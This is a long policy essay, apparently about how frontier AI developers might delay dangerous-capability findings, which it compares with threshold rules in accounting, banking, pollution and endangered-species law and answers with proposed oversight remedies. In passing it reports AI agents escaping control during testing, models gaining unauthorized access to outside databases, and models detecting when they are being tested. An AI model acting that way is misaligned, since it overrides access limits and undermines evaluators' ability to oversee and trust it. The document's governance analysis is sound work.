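The flexibility argument is partly right. If every sentence of a safety policy were enforceable, a careful company would remove its experimental goals, and the public would learn less about what it was trying to do. Anthropic might never have set its three-month schedule under such a rule. But the need for flexibility doesn't justify leaving firm commitments on internal use out of the enforceable document. Anthropic could keep its ambitious goals out of that document and still include a simple promise,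 such as testing each new model before most staff can use it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also seems to fit SB 53's definition of a framework, which is a company's documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The attorney general could argue that Anthropic must comply with both the scaling policy and its separate SB 53 framework. Even if a court disagreed, the ban on misleading statements would cover what Anthropic says about catastrophic risk in its scaling policy and risk reports.

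In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Under it, OpenAI should assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It should give each category a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, the Midas Project says that OpenAI published no levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

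OpenAI disputes the group's interpretation and says it complies with the law. It assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework and says the newer document explains how its practices correspond to regulation. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so the older process can't substitute for the newer one in that category.

OpenAI may have failed to follow its framework if it never assigned the levels, or may have failed to publish the results of its assessments if it assigned them but left them out of its release reports. The preview came out in June, and according to the Midas Project, the public still had no levels for it in September. Neither possibility shows that OpenAI was postponing an unwelcome finding, and by September it had publicly designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the other framework.

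Compared with Anthropic's case, OpenAI's suggests that a compliance document can create risk as well as reduce it. OpenAI wrote down a definite scale, and outsiders noticed that the numbers were missing. They could not have noticed this if the company had promised only to "consider" the four risks.

### How the state would learn of a missed test

California's legislators removed mandatory outside audits from SB 53 shortly before passing it. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, written at the time, predicted that catching violations would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

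The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, who are the most likely to know that a test has been delayed. Their company can't retaliate against them for telling the attorney general that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, as long as they reasonably believe this. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This protection is weaker when a developer's framework is vague. Missing a promised test date is a clear violation that an evaluator can report, but if the company promised only to test "regularly", the evaluator may have to show that the delay is dangerous.

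California has more powerful tools once it has a reason to investigate. At the end of September 2026, it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. His two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and the caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't cite SB 53. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal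 policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits.

These older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines could be tiny, since OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and 80 violations by each of the two named defendants would total $400,000. Taking away profits could matter much more, because it would cancel the gain from breaking a rule, whatever its size.

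OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Attorney General Bonta. Bonta alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the known incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

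The suit concerns unsafe testing, but it could also affect when companies test. Bonta objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them, which good elicitation often requires. If courts hold developers liable for accidents during tests, the sensible response is to secure the test environment, but a company could also test later, or leave the safeguards on and accept a lower score.

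In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another company's security to reach confidential data. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. If the monitoring duty applied to every frontier model, a company couldn't delay monitoring by delaying a determination, but the amendment wouldn't set a deadline for dangerous-capability tests.

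By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favour an early trigger, like the EU's, but they concern who is covered, not when a covered company must test.

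*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to let companies design their own risk management while governments check their claims. After the law's first year, the report finds that risks once considered hypothetical have become documented problems, including models that gained unauthorized access to outside databases. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also lists how detailed frameworks should be as an open design choice. This is probably the most important of the listed choices for delay, because a state can verify a test date only if the company has to give one.

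New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If developers there also write their own frameworks without required dates, New York will have the same problem as California in proving that a test or determination was late. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a check that California dropped.

An auditor can compare test records with a framework without waiting for an employee to come forward. If audits are annual and a company misses a test date at a random time, the next audit is about six months away on average, so an eight-week delay will usually be over before anyone outside notices. The prospect of later discovery could still deter the delay if the penalty is large enough. Auditors can easily establish that a test came 30 days after a stated deadline, but if the company promised only to test "promptly",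 they will have to decide for themselves what that means.

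## Measured delay under threshold rules outside AI

No AI law or safety framework has applied to enough companies for long enough for researchers to test statistically whether it causes delay. Twelve companies have published frameworks, but each has made only a handful of determinations, and there is no similar group without thresholds to compare them with. Researchers have more data from accounting, banking, air pollution and wildlife protection, where a finding also triggers costly duties and hundreds of companies, cities or landowners face the same rule.

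Accounting offers the closest parallel to a developer putting off a determination. In banking, the trigger itself responds slowly. Some cities pollute less on days when monitors are running. Some landowners act early to prevent a finding that would trigger obligations.

### Goodwill losses that companies didn't record

When a company buys a business for more than the value of its separate assets minus its debts, it records the difference as goodwill. American companies used to write goodwill down a little each year. In 2001 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, replaced this with a test. Managers estimate the business's current value, and the company records a loss only if the goodwill is worth less than the accounts show.

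Suppose a company's accounts list a division at $100 million, including $30 million of goodwill. If managers estimate that the division is worth $101 million, the test ends and the company records no loss. If they estimate $90 million, and the division's other assets are still worth $70 million, the goodwill is worth $20 million and the company must record a $10 million loss. The result depends on forecasts that nobody can verify, and managers can blame the economy if a forecast turns out wrong.

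In *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, Ramanna and Watts (2012) looked for companies that probably should have recorded a goodwill loss. They selected companies that had goodwill and whose stock market value had fallen below their recorded net worth for two year-ends in a row. In 86 of the 124 cases they found between 2003 and 2006 (69%), the company recorded no goodwill loss in the second year.

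The managers might have had good news that investors hadn't heard. If so, companies that recorded no loss should have been more likely to buy back their own shares, and their share prices should have done better over the following year. Ramanna and Watts found no reliable difference on either measure. They did find differences in what a loss would have cost the company or its managers:

| Share of companies with | No loss recorded | Loss recorded |
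|---|---|---|
| Net share buybacks | 24% | 24% |
| Net share purchases by insiders | 22% | 18% |
| Loan terms that a goodwill loss could breach | 78% | 63% |
| A cash bonus for the chief executive that year | 57% | 39% |

Losses were also smaller where the chief executive had been in office longer, and so was more likely to have made the acquisition. They were smaller too where more of the company's assets were hard to value.

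The goodwill may not have lost value, because other accounting rules can leave a company's recorded net worth above its market value. Requiring two bad years reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The differences in loan terms and bonuses are also fairly weak evidence, since chance alone would produce gaps that large about 7 to 9 times in 100. Avoiding a loss could also lead to bonuses, rather than bonuses leading companies to avoid losses, because a company that avoids a loss reports a higher profit and may reward it. The study shows only that companies hadn't recorded a loss by the second year, so it doesn't measure how many months late they were.

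The rule became looser in one respect in September 2011, when companies were allowed to first assess qualitatively whether they needed to run the test. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly had staff first check whether a model was "notably more capable". Hans Hoogervorst, a former chairman of the board that sets international accounting standards, said that losses under this kind of rule were almost bound to be "too little, too late".

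### Bank capital as a late trigger

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left if it paid all its debts, so it measures how much the bank can lose before its depositors are at risk. Since a 1991 law, falling capital has triggered a set of duties called prompt corrective action. A bank whose capital falls below 4% of its assets counts as undercapitalized and must submit a plan to restore it. Stricter measures apply below 3%, and at 2% regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days. (The full rule uses several ratios, and missing any one of the main ones is enough.)

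In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied how prompt corrective action worked during the financial crisis. Of the 295 banks that failed between January 2006 and September 2010, 270 went through the process first, and all 270 still cost the deposit insurance fund money. The fund's median loss on them was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without triggering the process. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

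Many of the triggers came very late. Forty per cent of the 270 banks had already fallen past the first threshold when they entered the process, and nearly half of the banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized. But regulators had usually noticed the trouble long before. GAO reviewed 252 failures and found that 82.5% of the banks had been on an internal watch list in the two years before they failed. Among those, the median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

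A bank's capital falls only when the bank records its losses, which can be well after a borrower stops paying, so overdue loans gave an earlier warning. In GAO's statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in overdue loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. Anthropic's evidence about the pace of its research lagged in a similar way.

These figures measure lateness but don't establish that bankers delayed deliberately. The banks that avoided the process were also larger and differently funded, so they make a poor control group, and a severe recession hit both groups. A joint review by the regulators' inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had implemented the rule appropriately. It attributed the poor results to the rule's reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn.

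Regulators had powers to act sooner, though, and often didn't use them. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no other enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. For banks that failed later, the share fell to about 22%, so regulators were getting faster under the same rule. In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* had found that regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. It proposed "tripwires" based on specific unsafe practices, which could have triggered action before a bank's capital fell.

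Of the 29 experts GAO had surveyed by 2011, 23 wanted to modify prompt corrective action, and one of their most popular options was to add another trigger, such as the quality of a bank's loans. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) suggested a ratio based on overdue loans and other nonperforming assets. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said the capital triggers did have one good effect, which is that banks often hold more capital than the rule requires to avoid coming near a threshold.

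### Recording loan losses in advance

Seven of GAO's experts put changes to accounting rules, including the rules for loan losses, among their top three reforms. Under the incurred-loss approach used at the time, a bank generally recorded a loss only when there was evidence that it had already happened. A bank could expect more borrowers to default the next year and still have no loss to record, so its capital looked healthy for longer.

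Accounting bodies replaced this with expected losses. The international standard, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018. The American one, usually called CECL, applied to most large listed banks from 2020 and to other banks from 2023. Suppose a bank makes $1 billion of new loans, expects to lose 2% of that over the life of the loans, and expects a quarter of the loss to come from defaults in the first year. On the first day it records:

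- nothing under the incurred-loss approach
- $5 million under the international standard, which counts only defaults expected in the next 12 months
- $20 million under the American standard, which counts all expected losses

The international standard still has a threshold. A bank must record the full $20 million only once the risk of default has increased "significantly", so it could delay recording the other $15 million by arguing that this hasn't happened. To limit this, the standard presumes a significant increase once a payment is more than 30 days overdue, unless the bank shows otherwise. The American standard doesn't require this finding, so a bank can't postpone it. But a bank makes its own forecasts under either standard, and an optimistic forecast can have the same effect as a late finding.

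It is hard to tell how much sooner banks now recognize losses. The American standard took effect for large banks only weeks before the pandemic, which worsened everyone's forecasts at once. In March 2020, Congress also allowed banks to postpone adopting the standard.

### Cleaner air on measurement days

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine-particle pollution below a national limit. If a county exceeds it, factories there face stricter permits and the area can lose federal highway money. A 1993 estimate put the cost of measuring particles every day at about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Because of the cost, the Environmental Protection Agency has let many sites measure only every sixth day, on a calendar it publishes in advance.

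In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air above 1,193 of these sites on measured days and on the other five days of the cycle. Little else should follow a six-day cycle, so a regular difference would suggest that people were responding to the monitoring schedule. The air was 1.6% more polluted on unmeasured days, and those days didn't differ significantly from one another. The gap was above 7% when the county's particle level had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

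A gap that size can change a finding. If pollution were 7% higher on unmeasured days all year, the true average would be:

(1 + 5 × 1.07) ÷ 6 = 1.058 times the recorded one

A county with a true average of 15.8 micrograms per cubic metre would then record 14.9, just under the limit of 15 in those years. This is only an illustration, because the 7% gap appeared in bad periods and the satellite doesn't measure quite the same thing as a ground monitor.

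Zou's study has the strongest design of the four because he could check places where nobody had a reason to respond. He found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When a site closed, the gap there disappeared.

The study has weaker evidence on who was responsible, because the satellite takes one reading at about 10:30 a.m. and can't identify a factory or an official. Zou found that local governments were about 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a measured day. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy, and the schedule appears to have influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. This suggests that some officials took the schedule into account, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

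In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) studied missed measurements, which are closer to a skipped evaluation. They tested whether monitors tended to be out of action on days when local governments themselves had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, already suspected of having been shut down deliberately, took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. These are a minority, and Mu and colleagues identified them from timing, without direct evidence of anyone's intentions.

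More frequent measurement seems to reduce gaming. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, though he saw signs that some of those sites could still be gamed. China's government introduced monitors that report continuously. *Informed Enforcement* found that officials then took more action against local polluters and targeted it better, and that pollution fell.

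Hiring outside firms to run the monitors may create a different problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, found a clear drop in air pollution in cities around the time they signed other contracts with the firms assigned to operate their monitoring stations. As the title suggests, a firm that wants a city's business may have a reason to make the city's pollution readings look better.

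### Trees cut before the woodpeckers arrived

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage the habitat of a protected species, but on private land the restriction starts only when the animal moves in. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, usually more than 70 years old. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. An owner could legally cut down pines that were old enough to attract the birds but did not yet have any.

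Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, used forest surveys of 1,199 plots in North Carolina from 1984 and 1990. They compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with plots near few or none, controlling for timber age and value, pine type and site quality. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut during those six years with no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance with 171 colonies within that distance, the average for the area where the birds were most common.

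That increase of 6.8 percentage points is substantial for a rule that didn't yet apply to most of those owners. But the woodpeckers weren't distributed randomly across plots. The highest densities were in five counties in the Sandhills region, where owners may have had other reasons to cut that the survey data didn't capture. At the low density found elsewhere on the coastal plain, seven colonies within 15 miles, the predicted chance was 44.3%, hardly different from the chance with no colonies.

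Other work mostly supports the result. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear-cut it. Michael's earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found the response among forestry companies but not among other private owners. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007) cited four studies of this kind, though the institute is a think tank that generally opposes regulation.

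The effect seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004) found it again in North Carolina data from the 1980s but saw little evidence of it in the 1990s. Meanwhile, the rule had become cheaper to comply with. A draft manual in 1992 roughly halved the acreage required for each colony, and from 1995 the Safe Harbor programme promised owners no further restrictions if they protected the woodpeckers they already had. The worked model of Heron's developer would predict this decline, since a smaller obligation leaves less to gain by avoiding the finding. But other things also changed in that decade, and the programme began only halfway through it, so the timing is at best weak evidence that the lower cost caused the decline.

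### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Field | Cases studied | Who supplies the evidence for a finding | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 124 company-years | The company's managers | Share price |
| Bank capital | 295 failed banks | The bank, with visits from examiners | The bank's failure and its cost |
| Air pollution | 1,193 monitoring sites | Government monitoring stations | Satellite |
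| Woodpeckers | 1,199 forest plots | Whoever finds the birds | Forest surveys and colony records |
| Frontier AI | Twelve published frameworks | The developer | Outside tests, mostly with the developer's permission |

The small number of AI developers is the hardest difference to overcome. If each of the twelve made three determinations a year, it would take more than three years to collect as many cases as Ramanna and Watts had, and about 33 years to match the woodpecker study. The cases would also vary much more, because companies use different tests and keep revising their thresholds. Lueck and Michael could detect a difference of seven percentage points only by comparing many plots, and Zou could detect a 1.6% gap only by averaging over thirteen years. A bias of similar size among AI developers would go undetected, so the lack of a documented case of strategic delay in AI is only weak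 evidence that it doesn't happen.

AI also has no independent check equivalent to the satellite. Outsiders can test a released model, but usually only with its safeguards on. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data came closest, but Anthropic agreed to that access, and a company that wanted to hide a late finding could refuse it.

The accounting evidence probably applies best to AI where thresholds are vague. Managers recorded smaller losses where their assets were harder to value, and a threshold such as "meaningful" help to a novice is at least as hard to verify as the value of an acquired business. AI developers could plausibly take longer to conclude that a model has crossed a vague threshold, whether because they are stalling or because they honestly view their own models favourably.

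Zou's results on frequency are harder to apply to AI. A monitor takes the same measurement of the same air every time, so running it more often fills in missing days. An AI model changes between tests, and a test that was informative in March may be too easy by September. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so even a developer that treats test days like any other could get an unrepresentative result.

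Public attention, however, should discourage AI companies from delays that outsiders can see. Journalists and watchdog groups follow every major AI release, and they noticed within weeks that Google hadn't published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The typical company in the goodwill study had about $210 million in assets, and few outsiders would have noticed if it hadn't recorded a loss. Public attention offers much less protection when a company uses a model only internally, which is more like the landowner's position before anyone has looked for woodpeckers.

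Avoiding a threshold isn't always harmful. A developer that removes a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens to stay below a threshold has made the model safer. But a developer that uses distillation to stay below the EU's compute threshold may leave most of the danger in place, which is closer to the case of a landowner who cuts down old pines and destroys what the law was meant to protect.

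## Procedures that reduce delay

Some procedures remove the benefit of delay, and others make delay easier to detect. Most block only one or two of the five ways a developer can change the date of a finding, and a few make one of the others more attractive.

| Procedure | Mainly blocks | Mainly leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test dates | Testing late; arguing that no test is due | Slow decisions; weak tests |
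| Obligations until a test lifts them | Testing late; slow decisions | Weak tests |
| Safety buffers | Nothing, but a delay does less harm | All five ways |
| Duties that rise in steps | Nothing completely, but a delay gains less | Weak tests at each step |
| Dated logs | Slow decisions; tests of old checkpoints | Arguing that no test is due |
| Penalties for late findings | Testing late | Weak tests; vague deadlines |
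| Evaluators embedded in the company | Weak tests; slow decisions | Anything outside their dates or scope |
| Auditors | Repeated lateness | Short delays between audits |
| Government review before release | Weak tests at release | Late tests of internal models |
| Protection for staff who report | Hidden results and decisions | Vague promises |
| Waiting periods | Use before testing | Weak tests; arguing that the rule doesn't apply |
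| Shared thresholds based on text prediction | Testing late | Gains that text prediction doesn't capture |

A company using any of these procedures can still rewrite its threshold unless someone else controls the text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. It also recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the Safety Advisory Group.

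### Test dates and interim obligations

A fixed test date lets outsiders check whether a company tested on time. Its main drawback is that frequent tests crowd out thorough ones, which is the reason Anthropic gave for lengthening the interval between tests. A date also achieves little if the company has no adequate test ready by then.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, has a rule that Stelling and colleagues quote in their review. If its models exceed certain benchmark scores before the company has adequate dangerous-capability evaluations, it will halt model development until the evaluations are ready. Engineers who see that a model has exceeded the scores must tell the company's leaders and board immediately.

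For Heron's developer, an eight-week halt that delayed the launch would cost $120 million in missed sales, far more than the $14.4 million it could gain by testing eight weeks late. Magic's rule therefore gives a company a strong reason to build its tests early. The rule's weakness is that Magic decides which tests are adequate. Magic also promises less once a test has found a dangerous capability: it will delay or pause development only "in the worst case". Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% on that criterion.

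Interim obligations work against slow decisions as well as late tests. If Heron's developer owes the full obligations until a test lifts them, an eight-week delay loses it $56 million. A charge of $1.8 million a week would be just enough to cancel the gain from waiting, but only for a developer that puts the chance of a crossing at 30%. The weekly charge needed at other values of p is:

p(c − h)

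At p = 0.9 this comes to $5.4 million, so a flat charge of $1.8 million would deter developers with less worrying models but not those with the most worrying ones. A charge of c − h, or $6 million a week, deters delay whatever the developer believes. However, a regulator won't know h, and deterring a developer that bears none of the harm would take the full $10 million. Setting the interim obligation fairly close to the full one is therefore safest.

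OpenAI similarly reviews a model's safety before staff use it and again before release. It now also requires safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It admits that these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Under this process, a manager who delays a review also delays use of the model. But OpenAI's own staff decide whether a model passes, and they could accept a weak test.

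### Buffers and rising duties

A safety buffer makes a late finding less dangerous. If Heron triggers an alert 12 weeks before it could do serious damage, an eight-week delay still leaves four weeks to act.

The buffer can also increase the developer's incentive to wait. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Heron has passed the alert level and a 30% chance that it has passed the real threshold. If the alert triggers the full obligations, testing now has an expected cost of $40 million (0.5 × $10 million × 8). Waiting still costs the developer only $9.6 million in harm, so it gains $30.4 million by delaying, about twice as much as without the buffer.

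It makes sense, then, to attach cheap duties to the alert and save the expensive ones for later. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. Google DeepMind's newer tier of tracked levels triggers only an assessment. Suppose that Heron has already reached a lower step, which costs its developer $2 million a week and doesn't reduce the harm. The gain from postponing the next finding by eight weeks falls to:

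0.3 × ($10m − $2m − $4m) × 8 = $9.6 million

The gain disappears if the lower step costs $6 million a week. A framework with several modest steps therefore gives a company less reason to stall than one with a single large step. However, every step needs its own tests and adds another definition to argue about. A very expensive top step also restores the incentive to stall, as OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical could have done.

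### Dated logs and penalties

A developer could keep a dated log of when it saved each checkpoint, when each test began and ended, what the result was, and when managers made their decision. This would make slow decisions as easy to see as late tests. The log should also include which model version the testers used and whether they had removed its refusals.

No existing AI rule seems to require such a log in full. The closest proposal is in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), which calls for companies to give approved government bodies their results from before and after adding safeguards, because either set can mislead on its own. A low score after safeguards might mean that Heron lacks the knowledge to explain how to make a pathogen, or only that its safeguards block the explanation. Bowen and colleagues found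 that leading companies rarely test both versions, and that the published results are often too vague to inform policy.

Logs are cheap to keep and make delays easier to detect, so much smaller fines can deter them. If a regulator catches 10% of delays, the fine needed to deter Heron's developer is $144 million. If logs raise the detection rate to 90%, a fine of $16 million is enough. However, logs only cover tests that the developer runs, and an engineer who has watched Heron solve a laboratory problem may never write it down.

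A regulator could set the penalty for late testing equal to the cost of the obligations the developer avoided. If Heron's test comes eight weeks late and finds a crossing, the developer would owe $80 million. With a 30% chance of a crossing, the expected penalty is $24 million, the same as the expected cost of testing on time. The developer also bears $9.6 million in harm, so waiting would leave it worse off. The regulator would not have to prove why the test was late.

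This penalty gives a developer that is already late a strong reason to want its model to pass. A weak test that misses half of all crossings would save it 0.15 × $80 million, or $12 million, in back payments alone. A charge for each week of lateness, whatever the test finds, doesn't have this effect. The charge needs to exceed $1.8 million a week if the regulator always notices the lateness. However, it also penalizes honest teams that run late, and a company can avoid it by never promising a date, so the law would have to set one.

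### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. The evaluator could notice a weak test or a stalled decision as it happens, which a reader of the final report can't do. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal law, together with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

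OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their terms vary a good deal, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
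- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't tell the public about results for models used only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, but none covers the timing of dangerous-capability tests. thezvi points out that they also don't check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, that the assessors can't read its internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The most promising item for this purpose is a second Transluce assessment, which both sides intend to hold in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions.

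A delay can easily fall outside a short visit. If an eight-week delay happens at a random time of year, the chance that it overlaps with a six-week visit is:

(8 + 6) ÷ 52 = 27%

Even if the visitors noticed every delay they overlapped with, a fine would have to exceed about $53 million to deter Heron's developer. A four-month visit raises the chance of overlapping with a delay to about 48%. The real figures are probably worse, because the company agrees to the visit dates and knows when it expects its results.

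The evaluators also need OpenAI's permission to be there. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is valuable because readers could learn something from a refusal to confirm a date. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to use this right sparingly.

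In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that neither company has fully kept the promise of employee-like access, partly because both have real intellectual property to protect. METR's newer terms at Anthropic come closer. A legal right of access would help most with companies that have never invited anyone in.

### Staff who report, auditors and government reviewers

Employees are present all year, and some will know the date of every test. Laws that protect them from retaliation cost companies very little and could raise the chance of detection more than a short visit would. Even with such laws, staff may not feel safe enough to speak. thezvi relays objections to OpenAI's new arrangements from three safety researchers recently fired by the company, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved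 with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. They argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could have a chilling effect.

A dated log would make reporting safer. An employee could tell a regulator to look at the entry for 12 June without taking documents out of the building or explaining what the result meant.

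Auditors can do the same check without a tip, though an annual audit usually comes too late to stop a short delay. thezvi doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and he worries that required tests and audits will be ineffective. This is less of a problem for timing than for most of a risk report's contents, because an auditor can easily check whether someone tested Heron by 30 June but may struggle to judge whether it is safe.

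A government could also reserve up to 30 days to examine a model before release. If the developer wants to sell Heron, this gives it a reason to submit the model promptly, because a late submission would postpone the launch. Adding the whole review to the existing schedule would cost about $64 million in missed sales, but submitting the model while safeguards were still being built would cost much less.

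However, a thorough test takes six weeks in the Heron example, so reviewers with only thirty days would have to rely on quicker tests or on the developer's own results. The law must also specify what happens if they haven't finished by day 30. If the developer may then release the model, the default is again that no obligations apply, and the developer gains by answering the reviewers' questions slowly.

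Internal use is the larger gap. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against postponing release unless the developer also postpones development and internal deployment. Its examples include Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for months and US export controls meant to delay Claude Fable. A company that delays only public release can keep using the model to build a better one while everyone outside waits. METR criticized testing only before release for much the same reason.

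### A waiting period that starts with a filed checkpoint

A rule on internal use could close this gap. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes that developers should not use a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until at least X days after filing its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if the weights change. The auditor can therefore confirm later, without holding a copy of the weights, that the company is using the checkpoint it filed.

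She suggests that legislators start with X at 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90. More capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, when a model works for a long time, or when it keeps memories between tasks.

If Heron's developer files the final checkpoint on 30 April, its staff can start using the model on 10 May with a 10-day wait, or on 29 July with a 90-day wait. With the 10-day wait, filing eight weeks late moves the start date to 5 July. In the worked model, people kept using Heron while it was untested, which this rule prohibits. If internal use is worth $5 million a week, the late filing costs the developer $40 million. It could save at most $24 million in obligations.

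The rule also makes it harder to test one version and use another, because a developer that files its March checkpoint gains no right to use the April one.

What else the rule blocks during the wait makes a large difference. annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well, and decided against it partly because developers would then pull out fewer checkpoints for testing. Suppose that Heron's developer would ordinarily file six checkpoints between January and April. If each filing stopped training for 10 days and delayed the launch by as much, the six would cost:

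60 ÷ 7 × $15 million = $129 million

The developer would pay $21 million and save $107 million by making only the last filing, and nobody would test Heron until training ended. Under her version, training continues during the wait, so an extra filing costs almost nothing. She also worries that halting training would create an overhang, in which researchers keep finding better methods and progress jumps when training resumes.

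Several problems remain:

- The clock runs whether or not the tests are any good. A developer could file Heron's hash, run one easy test and start using the model on day 10. annawang mentions that a wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition. That would bring slow decisions under the rule, but someone would have to judge the condition.
- The rule covers a model family only once one of its checkpoints is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete a wait. A developer can argue about "substantially", much as it can argue about a "meaningful" update.
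- A developer that first claims a model falls outside the rule, and later finds that it doesn't, would face a penalty that she leaves undecided. A large one would deter false claims, but would also deter a company from looking again at an honest mistake.
- A patch changes the hash. If testers find a flaw on day nine, fixing it restarts the wait, so managers in a hurry may prefer to use the flawed version.

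As an emergency exception, the auditor can allow early use of one named checkpoint to respond to a specific incident, for example when a model is already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission.

### Sixty days, fourteen days and six weeks

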